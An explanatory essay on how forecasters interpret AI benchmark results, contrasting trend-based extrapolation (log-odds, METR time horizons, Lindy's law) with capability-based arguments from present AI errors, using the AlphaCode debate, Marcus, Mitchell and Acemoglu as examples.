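# Judging AI by its rate of progress or by its present abilities: how forecasters read surprising benchmark results

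## Two ways to argue from a benchmark result

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be mathematics problems, bugs in real software or puzzles from programming contests. Forecasters watch the state of the art, which is the best result any system has achieved on a benchmark by a given date, because little else about AI progress is measured in numbers. To forecast next year's scores from today's, they have to decide which facts about a result matter. Some commentators look mainly at how fast scores have been rising, while others look at what the system can and cannot do and why it fails. These two approaches often lead to very different forecasts from the same evidence, as happened in an argument from early 2022.

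### The dispute over AlphaCode

On 2 February 2022 DeepMind, Google's sister company for AI research, announced AlphaCode, a system that enters programming contests. Contestants have about three hours to solve between five and ten problems. Each problem is a few paragraphs of English, often including an irrelevant story, with example inputs and the correct outputs. The contestant must devise an algorithm and write a program that passes hidden tests within a time limit.

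Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe a method that relies heavily on brute force. They trained a language model on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on past contest problems with their solutions. For each new problem, the model wrote up to a million candidate programs. The system ran these on the example inputs and discarded every program that gave a wrong output, which removed about 99% of them. It then grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on further inputs that a second model had generated, and submitted at most ten programs, starting with the largest groups.

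AlphaCode solved 34.2% of one set of held-out problems with a million candidates per problem, and 29.6% of a second set with 100,000. All of these problems were newer than the training data, to guard against contamination (test questions or their answers appearing in the training data). DeepMind also simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten contests on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants. Its estimated rank was in the top 54.3% on average, ranging from the top 21% in one contest to the top 74% in another. DeepMind's public announcement, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), put the system at about the level of the median competitor and "far from winning competitions". In the announcement, Codeforces founder Mike Mirzayanov said he had been sceptical because even simple contest problems require inventing an algorithm.

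In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked through the sample problems and found the result "absolutely astounding". One problem, presented as a story about singers, required solving a system of linear equations. AlphaCode found a shortcut that takes time proportional to the system's size, whereas the textbook method takes time proportional to the cube of its size. Critics complained that AlphaCode needed a million tries, had trained on millions of human solutions, solved only a third of the problems, and worked only in an artificial setting that supplies a complete specification and worked examples. Aaronson granted all of this but thought it missed the point. He compared the critics to people complaining about the grammar of a dog that could hold conversations in English, because he was judging AlphaCode against the AI of 20 to 25 years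 earlier, when he was a student.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, also called the achievement astonishing, but his *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022) raised two cautions about how the system got its score. The first concerned the number of candidate programs, which Davis thought had a good deal of "monkeys typing Hamlet" about it. AlphaCode needed about a million candidates (10^6) to solve a third of the problems, with programs of around 20 lines. If the number required multiplies by the same factor for every further 20 lines, a program of 200 lines, a normal assignment for a second-year student, would need (10^6)^10, or 10^60, candidates, which no computer could ever generate. Davis considered this a reasonable expectation and said it should be tested.

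Davis's second caution was that AlphaCode depended on the example inputs and outputs to discard bad candidates. He estimated that without them its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100, whereas human contestants find the examples helpful but could mostly manage without them. Outside contests, programmers don't get a complete specification with matching test cases. Aaronson did not disagree. When a professional developer commented on his post that the hard part of the job is finding out what the customer wants, he replied that this was a huge part of practical software development and likely to be harder for AI.

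### Which feature of the result predicts the future

Aaronson and Davis accepted the same result, including the number of candidates and the dependence on examples, but they disagreed about what it implied for future AI. Aaronson's comparison with the AI of his student days is an example of trajectory-based reasoning, which forecasts AI from how fast its measured performance has been improving. On this view, the present system's faults are mostly temporary, and the next system will have fewer of them. Davis's note is an example of capability-based reasoning, which forecasts AI from what present systems can and cannot do, and from why they fail. In this approach, the faults are informative because they show which tasks the method will not be able to do, however impressive its score.

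Li and colleagues' data partly support both arguments. Their larger model, without the grouping step, solved 16.9% of problems with 1,000 candidates each, 23.9% with 10,000, 28.2% with 100,000 and 31.8% with a million. The gain from each tenfold increase fell from 7.0 percentage points to 4.3 and then to 3.6. The method seems to be nearing its limit, and Li and colleagues say that the costs "quickly become prohibitive". But they also found that larger models gain more from each tenfold increase, so a better model can reach a given score with exponentially fewer candidates. If models keep improving, Davis's figure of 10^60 will shrink. The larger model's measured advantage was modest, since a model less than a quarter of its size still solved 30.1% with a million candidates. However, DeepMind had cut the larger model's training short for lack of computing power, so the comparison may understate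 the benefit of size.

Neither argument was enough for a forecast in February 2022. Aaronson's relies on two data points some twenty years apart, which show progress but are too little to estimate its rate reliably, and he predicted only that programming would "look different". Davis's argument is about AlphaCode's method, and it leaves open how long the field would keep using it. Later programming contests provided the missing evidence.

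The labels are also better applied to arguments than to people. For example, Aaronson updated his post with a colleague's observation, which matches Davis's first caution, that a million candidates could be roughly exponential in the length of the program, which would limit how far the approach can scale.

The same pattern appeared four months later, in an exchange about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalled that the psychologist Steven Pinker, Davis and others had been more struck by the model's blunders, while he had been more struck by its abilities. As he told it, both sides agreed that GPT-3 was mind-bogglingly impressive and that it was just a text predictor, but they disagreed about which point mattered more. He also noticed that when people on opposite sides gave probabilities for concrete outcomes by 2030, their estimates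 were much closer than their rhetoric.

In this debate, an "optimist" is someone who expects fast progress, whether or not they welcome it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took part in the same exchanges and, by Aaronson's account, was terrified of how powerful systems like GPT-3 would become, so he counts as an optimist in this sense. Aaronson himself was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on AI safety.

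### Percentages and log-odds

A forecaster who argues from a rate of progress needs a scale to measure it on, and the choice of scale matters more than it appears to.

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, which is easy to understand but can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes one system from another. Progress then seems to stop, even if the systems are still improving.

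A common remedy is to convert the percentage into log-odds. If p is the share of tasks solved, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and the scale runs on without limit in both directions, so it does not squash gains near either end. Here are four rises in score, measured three ways:

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Ratio of scores | Gain in log-odds |
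|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 1.02 | 0.71 |

A rise from 10% to 20% is five times as large as a rise from 2% to 4% in percentage points, but the two are nearly equal in log-odds. A rise from 10% to 12% is less than a third as large in log-odds as one from 2% to 4%, though both are two percentage points. If a system starts at 2% and its log-odds rise by 0.75 a year, it will score about 4%, 8%, 16% and 29% over the next four years. Those scores look like accelerating progress when plotted as percentages, but they form a straight line when plotted as log-odds.

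The size of AlphaCode's jump depends much more on the starting score when measured in log-odds than in percentage points. Li and colleagues reported that earlier systems solved between 1% and 5% of problems, on older datasets that are not strictly comparable. Starting from 1% rather than 5% makes the rise to 34.2% 33 percentage points instead of 29, but 3.9 in log-odds instead of 2.3. The log-odds scale magnifies small differences near zero, which can be useful, but on a 100-question test the difference between 2% and 4% is only two questions.

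Changing the scale also doesn't change which tasks are in the test. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A sudden rise of 20 percentage points means the system solved 60 more problems. Perhaps it got much better at mathematics, or perhaps those 60 problems were similar and a single missing skill had blocked them all. The post recommends using such scores for rough rankings and no longer reading meaning into the shape of the curve. This problem weakens arguments from the rate of progress more than arguments from present abilities, because a rate requires a scale and a list of things a system cannot do does not. But arguments from present abilities also depend on a scale when they cite a score, as in "it only solves a third of them".

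### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, is a natural measure of growth for quantities that have no ceiling. Something that grows from 10 to 80 in eighteen months has doubled three times, so its doubling time is six months. Doubling times do not suit percentage scores, because a score that starts at 10% reaches 80% after three doublings and cannot double again.

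The best-known measure without a ceiling is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. It comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, had each AI model attempt each task about eight times, and fitted this curve to each model's results:

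p = sigmoid(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and sigmoid(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The values of h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, with the log-odds of success dropping by the same amount each time the task doubles in length.

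For a model with a 50% horizon (h) of two hours and a β of 1, the formula gives a 67% chance of success on a one-hour task and 33% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. In real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They fitted a constant doubling time to the rise in 50% horizons, from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025).

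The time horizon is easy to misread. It measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work on its own, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these people are more like new hires than people who already know the project. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed another third.

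Because of how the curve is fitted, a model's time horizon can fall when its scores improve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports an experiment on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic with a horizon of about 12 hours. When the analyst changed all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the horizon fell to nine hours. The formula assumes near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve and move its 50% point towards longer tasks. METR also regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable on that set of tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were describing the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

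The other widely used measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number per model, giving more credit for doing well on the harder ones. The units are arbitrary, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so only differences between models are meaningful.

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that capability scores of this kind closely track the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). The same models therefore follow a straight line on a chart of the index and an exponential curve on a chart of the time horizon, and a reader who has seen only the first chart will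 probably be less alarmed.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither chart can be right, because no existing measure has steps that always represent the same amount of improvement, the way one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. The post on the y-axis problem is less critical of time horizons because hours mean something outside the test, but an extra hour may not add the same difficulty for an AI at every point on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold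 increases and look identical on METR's chart.

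## The case for judging AI by its rate of improvement

In his September 2025 essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, compared the public discussion of AI to the first weeks of the Covid pandemic. He recalled that politicians and journalists looked at the number of cases, which was still small, and paid little attention to how fast it was growing. He thinks commentators on AI are repeating the mistake. They see a model get things wrong and conclude that AI will never do the job properly, or they notice little difference between two successive models and conclude that progress has stopped.

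Steady doubling is easy to underestimate because most of the growth comes late. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski notes in *Exponentially counterintuitive* that, as a rule of thumb, ten doublings make a quantity about a thousand times larger. If AI time horizons double every seven months, ten doublings take a little under six years, and at the halfway point the horizon has grown only 32-fold. Kucharski also recommends writing predictions down, because people who fail to imagine exponential growth tend to forget afterwards that they failed.

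Schrittwieser predicted in writing that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. The leading model on METR's chart at the time was GPT-5, at two hours and 17 minutes, so reaching eight hours required about 1.8 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would have happened around the end of August 2026. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time during 2025 at about 135 days, which would bring the date forward to April. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's results, shows Claude Opus 4.6 passing a full working day in February 2026, at about 12 hours.

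Extrapolation succeeded here, with some qualifications. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, and GPT-5's own horizon rose by 55% on the new set, so some of the apparent growth came from the change in tasks. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can work unsupervised all day. And extrapolators can expect too much progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach eight hours by August 2025, and when they didn't, he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate.

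The Covid comparison has a weakness too. Epidemiologists in early 2020 understood why cases were growing, and they knew that cases could rise much further because almost everyone was susceptible. Nobody can work out in the same way how much further AI can improve.

### Forecasters who called the turn too early

The usual reply to people like Schrittwieser is that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that look exponential at first and later flatten out. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) finds this reply annoying but accepts that it's true, and he gives the airspeed record as an example. The record rose through three or four generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because the last generation had reached its limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for another. He objects that people who know a curve must flatten eventually often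 assume it will flatten soon.

Alexander's examples come from a mock "Hall Of Fame" of forecasters who made this mistake. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, but they have kept falling. South Korea's may have flattened in 2025, but Colombia's and Chile's were still going down. For solar power, Alexander uses a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares actual deployment with successive official forecasts. Each forecast shows annual additions levelling off, but growth continued each time. (Alexander attributes the forecasts to a "World Energy Organization", but WEO stands for the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency.) He gives first place to a Wharton team that fitted curves to METR's data in early 2026 and projected a slowdown, which the next model's result contradicted.

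These cases show that experts can predict the end of a trend too early many times in a row, but not how often trends outlast such predictions, because Alexander collected only errors in one direction. Someone else could compile a similar list of people who expected trends to continue for too long.

A fairer test needs a large set of trends, including the disappointing ones. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran one on the costs of 53 technologies. They put themselves at successive points in the past, pretended not to know what came next, and made forecasts with a very simple formula:

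forecast of log cost in τ years = log cost now + (average yearly change so far × τ)

They then compared the forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, because each year's surprise shifts every later value. But the errors followed a similar pattern across technologies, so Farmer and Lafond could attach probabilities to a forecast. For example, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Several of the 53 trends broke, but the method remained useful with those breaks included.

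This is better evidence for trajectory-based reasoning than the hall of fame. The method also doesn't assume that things improve. The price of coal had no long-term trend over 150 years, and American nuclear power became two or three times more expensive, while experts underestimated its costs by a factor of about three for decades. The method is limited as a guide to AI because Farmer and Lafond studied unit costs, which are easier to compare over time than test scores. Their formula also produces a range of outcomes around a trend line, so a forecast that gives only the line leaves out most of the result.

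### What the argument assumes

Put as premises, the case runs like this:

1. AI performance has followed a steep upward trend for years.
2. The causes of that trend are still operating.
3. No one has shown that a limit is close.
4. So we should expect the trend to continue for at least the next few years.

Forecasters such as Benjamin Todd and Ajeya Cotra have put dates and numbers on such arguments. The conclusion is only probable, and each premise is open to dispute.

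The record of steep improvement is the least controversial part of the case. Even the philosopher Dan Williams, who describes himself as a sceptic about imminent superintelligence, accepts it in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He reports that METR's time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024, so the trend has steepened rather than holding steady. Its present slope is also uncertain. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth in a year from about tenfold to about seventeenfold.

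It is harder to say whether the causes are still operating, because people understand only some of them. According to Alexander, forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost, and those who have studied the matter think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. Forecasters are less sure how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data. Nobody really knows why larger models are better, or whether further increases in size might stop helping.

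One objection is that a smooth trend may consist of many separate innovations, each with its own S-curve, as with propellers and jets. The overall line stays straight only if each new innovation arrives before the last one levels off, which isn't guaranteed. The reply is that forecasters who focus on the causes they can name tend to overlook those nobody has thought of yet, so they see too many bottlenecks. Both points seem right to methodical forecasters of either school, and together they make the premise plausible over a few years but weak over decades.

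AI may also be contributing to its own progress. Williams cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025, probably mostly because AI is helping with the research. How far this feedback loop can go is a separate question from whether the trend continues, and a forecaster can trust one trend line without trusting all of them. The futurist Ramez Naam was among the early forecasters of the solar boom, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he is sceptical about how far the loop can go.

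In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) uses the sceptics' record to support the claim that no one has shown a nearby limit to AI progress. He reviews doubts that Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023. One concerned a question GPT-3 got wrong, which asked how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander had expected larger models to overcome such failures, while Pinker had not. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by autumn 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alexander concludes that progress will level off at some point, but that there is no compelling argument for any particular level, including just below human level.

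Alexander's polemic targets one opponent, so it's a poor sample of sceptical forecasts. Still, someone who has wrongly placed the limit of AI just above the latest model three times needs a new reason to make the same prediction a fourth time. But those mistakes don't show that the limit is far away. Failing to find a limit is good evidence against one only if people would probably have found it, and Alexander says that much of the process is opaque.

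### Lindy's law

Alexander advises understanding the process if possible. For people who distrust every model of AI progress, he offers Lindy's law as a default. Under this law, a thing of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. For example, a book that has been in print for forty years will probably stay in print for another forty.

He explains it with geysers. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers sees a sign saying that this one last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived by chance at the very end of an enormous cycle. If the sign says the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another within the hour is likely.

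The formula follows from the same assumption, that the observer arrives at a random moment. Suppose a trend has lasted T years so far and will last L years in total. The share of its life that has already passed, T/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if L is less than T + s, which is the same as saying that T/L is greater than T/(T + s). The chance of that is:

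P(ends within s years) = 1 − T/(T + s) = s/(T + s)

For the ten-minute geyser, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is 60/70, or 86%. For AI, Alexander dates the trend from 2019, which many people treat as the beginning of the "scaling era". The trend was therefore seven years old when he wrote in May 2026, so it had a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years and a 50% chance of lasting at least another seven.

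The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used the same formula to predict how long things would last, from Broadway plays to the human species. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) shows that the random-moment argument behind it works only for an observer who doesn't yet know the thing's age. Once the observer knows the age, the answer depends on what they believe about how long such things last. If trends always lasted exactly ten years, a seven-year-old trend would have three years left, regardless of the formula.

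Caves made the point with a bet on dogs. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, picked the six that were over ten years old, and offered Gott two-to-one odds on a $1,000 bet that each would not live to twice its current age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long. Gott declined the bets, and all six dogs were dead by 2008.

Caves accepts the formula where an observer can't identify any relevant timescale. In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) derives it more soundly for such cases, starting from a problem that Pierre-Simon Laplace solved two centuries ago. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is, and every value from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at the start. Each year the trend survives is evidence that the chance is low. After seven years, by Laplace's rule, the chance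 of the trend ending in the next year is 1/9, and the chance of it ending within the next two is 20%, close to Alexander's 22%.

This also answers the objection that the Lindy effect doesn't apply to trends. People often explain the effect by saying that old books or institutions have become tougher, which makes little sense for a trend. In Ord's version, nothing has to become tougher, because only the observer's information changes.

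This version assumes that a trend's risk of ending is fairly steady, and there are reasons to think that AI's isn't. Progress has depended on rapidly growing spending, which must get harder to sustain as it grows. Ord shows that if the yearly risk rises in proportion to the trend's age, the chance of survival becomes the square of the earlier figure, and the chance of ending within two years goes from 22% to 40%. If the risk rises exponentially, as the risk of death does for people in later life, the Lindy effect disappears.

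Alexander states the law as a claim about how long a process will continue "on average", but his 22% comes from the version in which the *median* remaining life equals the present age. Ord shows that the two versions cannot both hold. If the average remaining life equals the present age, the same square appears in the calculation, the two-year figure is again 40%, and the median remaining life of a seven-year-old trend is only 2.9 years.

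### When to start the clock

A bigger difficulty is the choice of T. Alexander calls the 2019 date somewhat arbitrary, and other dates are at least as natural. He says we should count from the last time the trend changed shape. One candidate is September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives the chance that the trend would end within two years of May 2026, for five starting points and both versions of the law.

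| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Median version | Average version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (June 2018) | 8 years | 20% | 36% |
| The "scaling era" (2019) | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| METR's faster trend (early 2024) | 2.4 years | 45% | 70% |
| First reasoning models (September 2024) | 1.7 years | 54% | 79% |
| Speed-up at Anthropic (October 2025) | 0.6 years | 77% | 95% |

This default is supposed to work without any knowledge of AI, but it gives anything from 20% to 95% depending on choices that require some. With Alexander's own version of the formula, moving the start from 2019 to the first reasoning models is enough to change the forecast from "probably continues" to roughly even odds.

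The high figures support a sceptic's case less than they appear to. They are chances that the trend changes, and the changes in 2024 and 2025 were accelerations, which are a poor reason to think AI will probably slow down. If the pace since 2024 does end, one possibility is a return to doubling every seven months, which is still more than threefold growth a year. A forecaster who wants the chance of falling below that older rate has good reason to count from 2019, because the later changes were all accelerations.

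Choosing a reference class, the group of cases treated as comparable, raises a similar problem. AI research has had two "winters", roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, when funding and enthusiasm collapsed. Someone who counts these as broken trends will expect another. But computers kept getting better at chess during both winters. Whether the trend broke depends on whether it is measured by funding, public enthusiasm or performance.

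### A model or a default

Alexander finishes by demanding that anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level either present a model or explain why they reject the default. Presenting a model means giving numbers for things like data centre growth and algorithmic improvement, and explaining where existing work, such as the AI Futures Timeline Model, goes wrong. Someone without a model is treating AI as a black box, and Alexander asks why that person doesn't use Lindy's law.

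The demand is fair when applied to the statement he criticizes, "All exponentials become sigmoids." It gives no date, so it can't support a confident claim that AI will stop short of any particular level. Even the 54% figure leaves a nearly even chance that the trend continues unchanged for two years, which is enough to matter to anyone worried about where it leads.

But a sceptic has more options than Alexander allows. One is to replace Lindy's law with Farmer and Lafond's method, which also needs no theory of the technology but has a record of past errors. It would produce a spread of growth rates around the recent average, wide because the AI record is short, and the forecaster wouldn't have to decide when the trend began or what would count as its end. No one has shown that AI time horizons behave like the costs of those 53 technologies, but that seems a smaller assumption than treating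 AI as a geyser. A sceptic could also accept the trend and dispute what people infer from it, as Williams does when he grants that enthusiasts are right about the direction of AI but doubts them on speed and scale.

As a default, Lindy's law also constrains optimists, though this gets less attention. It gives the trend a 41% chance of lasting ten more years if the trend began in 2019, and a 15% chance if it began with the first reasoning models. Someone who extends METR's line to 2036 and treats the result as the likely outcome therefore needs a model to justify that forecast, as much as a sceptic does.

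## The case for judging AI by what it can and cannot do now

Forecasters who argue from present abilities prefer to rely on what they can observe. Anyone can find out what an AI model does today by giving it tasks and checking the answers, but forecasters have to infer a rate of progress from several such results.

This gives them a real advantage, which a made-up example can put in numbers. Suppose the best model scored 20% on a benchmark last year and the best one now scores 30%, with a sampling error of about three points on each score. If scores keep rising at the same rate, they will reach 60% in three years. That forecast is four times this year's score minus three times last year's, so it magnifies the errors in both:

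error in the forecast = 3 × √(4² + 3²) = 15 points

The error in the projected score is five times the error in the present score, not counting any doubt about whether the trend will continue in a straight line. More measurements would reduce the projection's error, but forecasters often have only a few that they can compare.

Someone who uses a present score as a forecast assumes that little will change. In this example, today's score predicts the score in three years better than the extended line does only if the true rate of progress is below about five points a year. Defenders of the argument therefore also need a reason to think that present limits will last. They usually point to the kinds of error AI systems make, or to the gap between the tasks AI has mastered and the tasks it hasn't.

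### What errors reveal about a system

In March 2022, a month after DeepMind announced AlphaCode, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, is the method behind AlphaCode, GPT-3 and nearly all recent AI. Marcus and Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 the start of a story in which a thirsty person with a cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus also describes an image classifier that labelled an apple as an iPod because someone had put a piece of paper reading "iPod" in front of it.

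A forecaster can learn more from mistakes like these than from correct answers. A system that labels an apple correctly might have learned what apples look like, or it might be relying on a clue that usually appears with them. The mistake with the paper makes the first explanation much less likely. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, calls it shortcut learning when a system picks up statistical associations in its training data that produce correct answers for the wrong reasons. Shortcuts work on test questions that resemble the training data and fail elsewhere. Someone who has identified the shortcut can therefore predict which new tasks the system will get wrong, which is not possible from a trend line.

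However, it's often hard to tell what an error means. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) reports the results of 39 models on visual tests from human psychology. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 55.9%. On some tasks that people find extremely easy, models score well above chance but far from perfectly. The researchers read this as a sign that the models rely on recognising familiar concepts instead of genuine reasoning. But a system that has the ability and uses it unreliably would also get such scores. If the ability is missing, progress may require a new method, whereas more training might fix unreliability.

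When models from different companies all fail on the same questions, the weakness probably lies in something they share. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, all eight models initially tested got 461 of the 2,876 questions (16%) wrong in all three runs. The newer GPT-6-Astra was added later. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a different pattern on tasks such as counting the regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 did best of six leading models but solved only 9 of 85 problems, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. There was little overlap between the problems that different models solved. This suggests the models don't all have the same fixed set of abilities, although with scores this low, luck could produce much the same pattern.

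### The first-step fallacy

Even a system that makes no strange errors may be good at only one kind of task. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that AI researchers had ignored this since the field began. He called their mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to believe that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in true AI, so that any improvement in any program counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

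Mitchell, who quotes both brothers, shows that people have continued to describe new AI systems as steps towards something larger. Commentators called the chess computer Deep Blue a first step in an AI revolution, IBM called its quiz-playing system Watson a first step into a new era of computing, and some people saw GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence.

The monkey comparison is a serious challenge to forecasting from past progress because it applies even when the data are correct. A monkey that keeps finding taller trees will keep setting height records, and a chart of those records will slope upwards. A forecaster who extends that line to the moon has measured the heights correctly but has not asked how far climbing can go.

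Mitchell also thinks people misjudge how far AI has to go, partly because they judge how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for them. Chess and advanced mathematics are hard for people, so a machine that does them seems close to human intelligence. But perception and movement, which people manage without thinking, have been harder to automate, a pattern called Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Benchmark names can also mislead, because researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure. When a system beats people on a "reading comprehension" test, journalists report that computers read better than humans, though the test covers a narrow version of the skill and systems may score well by using shortcuts. Mitchell also doubts that intelligence can be separated from having a body, and she thinks common sense remains the main obstacle.

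The monkey comparison falls short because people know that no tree reaches the moon, but they don't know whether AI methods have a similar limit. Mitchell herself wrote that researchers were still debating whether larger networks and more data could produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

Later events only partly supported her argument. She had listed making sense of a scene, walking down a crowded pavement, and carrying on a conversation among the things that are easy for people and hardest for machines. Language models learned to hold conversations within a couple of years, and the same general method also produced systems that write software and prove theorems, which is a lot of carry-over between tasks that look quite different. But her claim that perception would be harder for machines than mathematics still describes the models of 2026 well.

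### Marcus on scaling

Marcus's 2022 essay applies a similar argument to scaling laws, the pattern in which language models improve predictably as they grow and train on more data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found this pattern in 2020. Marcus objected that the models had improved at predicting words, which isn't the same as comprehension. He also pointed out that these "laws" are only observed regularities, like Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips that arguably began to slow after several decades. He cited research in which larger models were already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

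He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rules and variables of ordinary software. As evidence, he described a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time so that players can't memorise it. A program that used only symbols beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of three to one.

In a May post on X, Marcus (2026) complained that people misremember the essay. He said it was about whether scaling up pure language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, and that it made no claim about the upper limits of AI. He considers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a vindication because it combines a language model with code interpreters and other conventional software.

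He has a point, since the essay argues at length for such hybrids. But it also suggests that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns, and its title encouraged readers to expect a slowdown. It is also debatable how much of Claude Code's success comes from the symbolic tools rather than from the neural network that controls their use.

For a forecaster, this question of credit matters less than timing. A reader who accepted everything Marcus wrote in 2022 would still have had to guess how soon researchers would add the missing parts. By his own account, they did so within about four years. Davis's argument about AlphaCode also left the timing open.

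Marcus's more recent position is mostly about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (13 November 2026), he writes that language models are still unreliable and poor at following instructions, and that profits remain elusive. He accepts that one could argue things are improving, but thinks they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested. He also admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. His forecast about the investment could come true even if AI's abilities keep growing quickly, because companies can lose money on a technology that works.

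### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu used present abilities to make a numerical forecast. In a paper he circulated in 2024 and published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimates how much AI will add over ten years to total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He relies on a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

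productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Ege Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, sets out where the inputs come from:

1. About 20% of tasks in the United States, weighted by wages, are exposed to automation by language models.
2. It would be cost-effective to automate about 23% of those. (This figure comes from a study of computer vision, because no equivalent existed for language models.)
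3. Automation cuts the labour cost of a task by about 30%. Labour is about half the total cost, so the total saving is about 15%.

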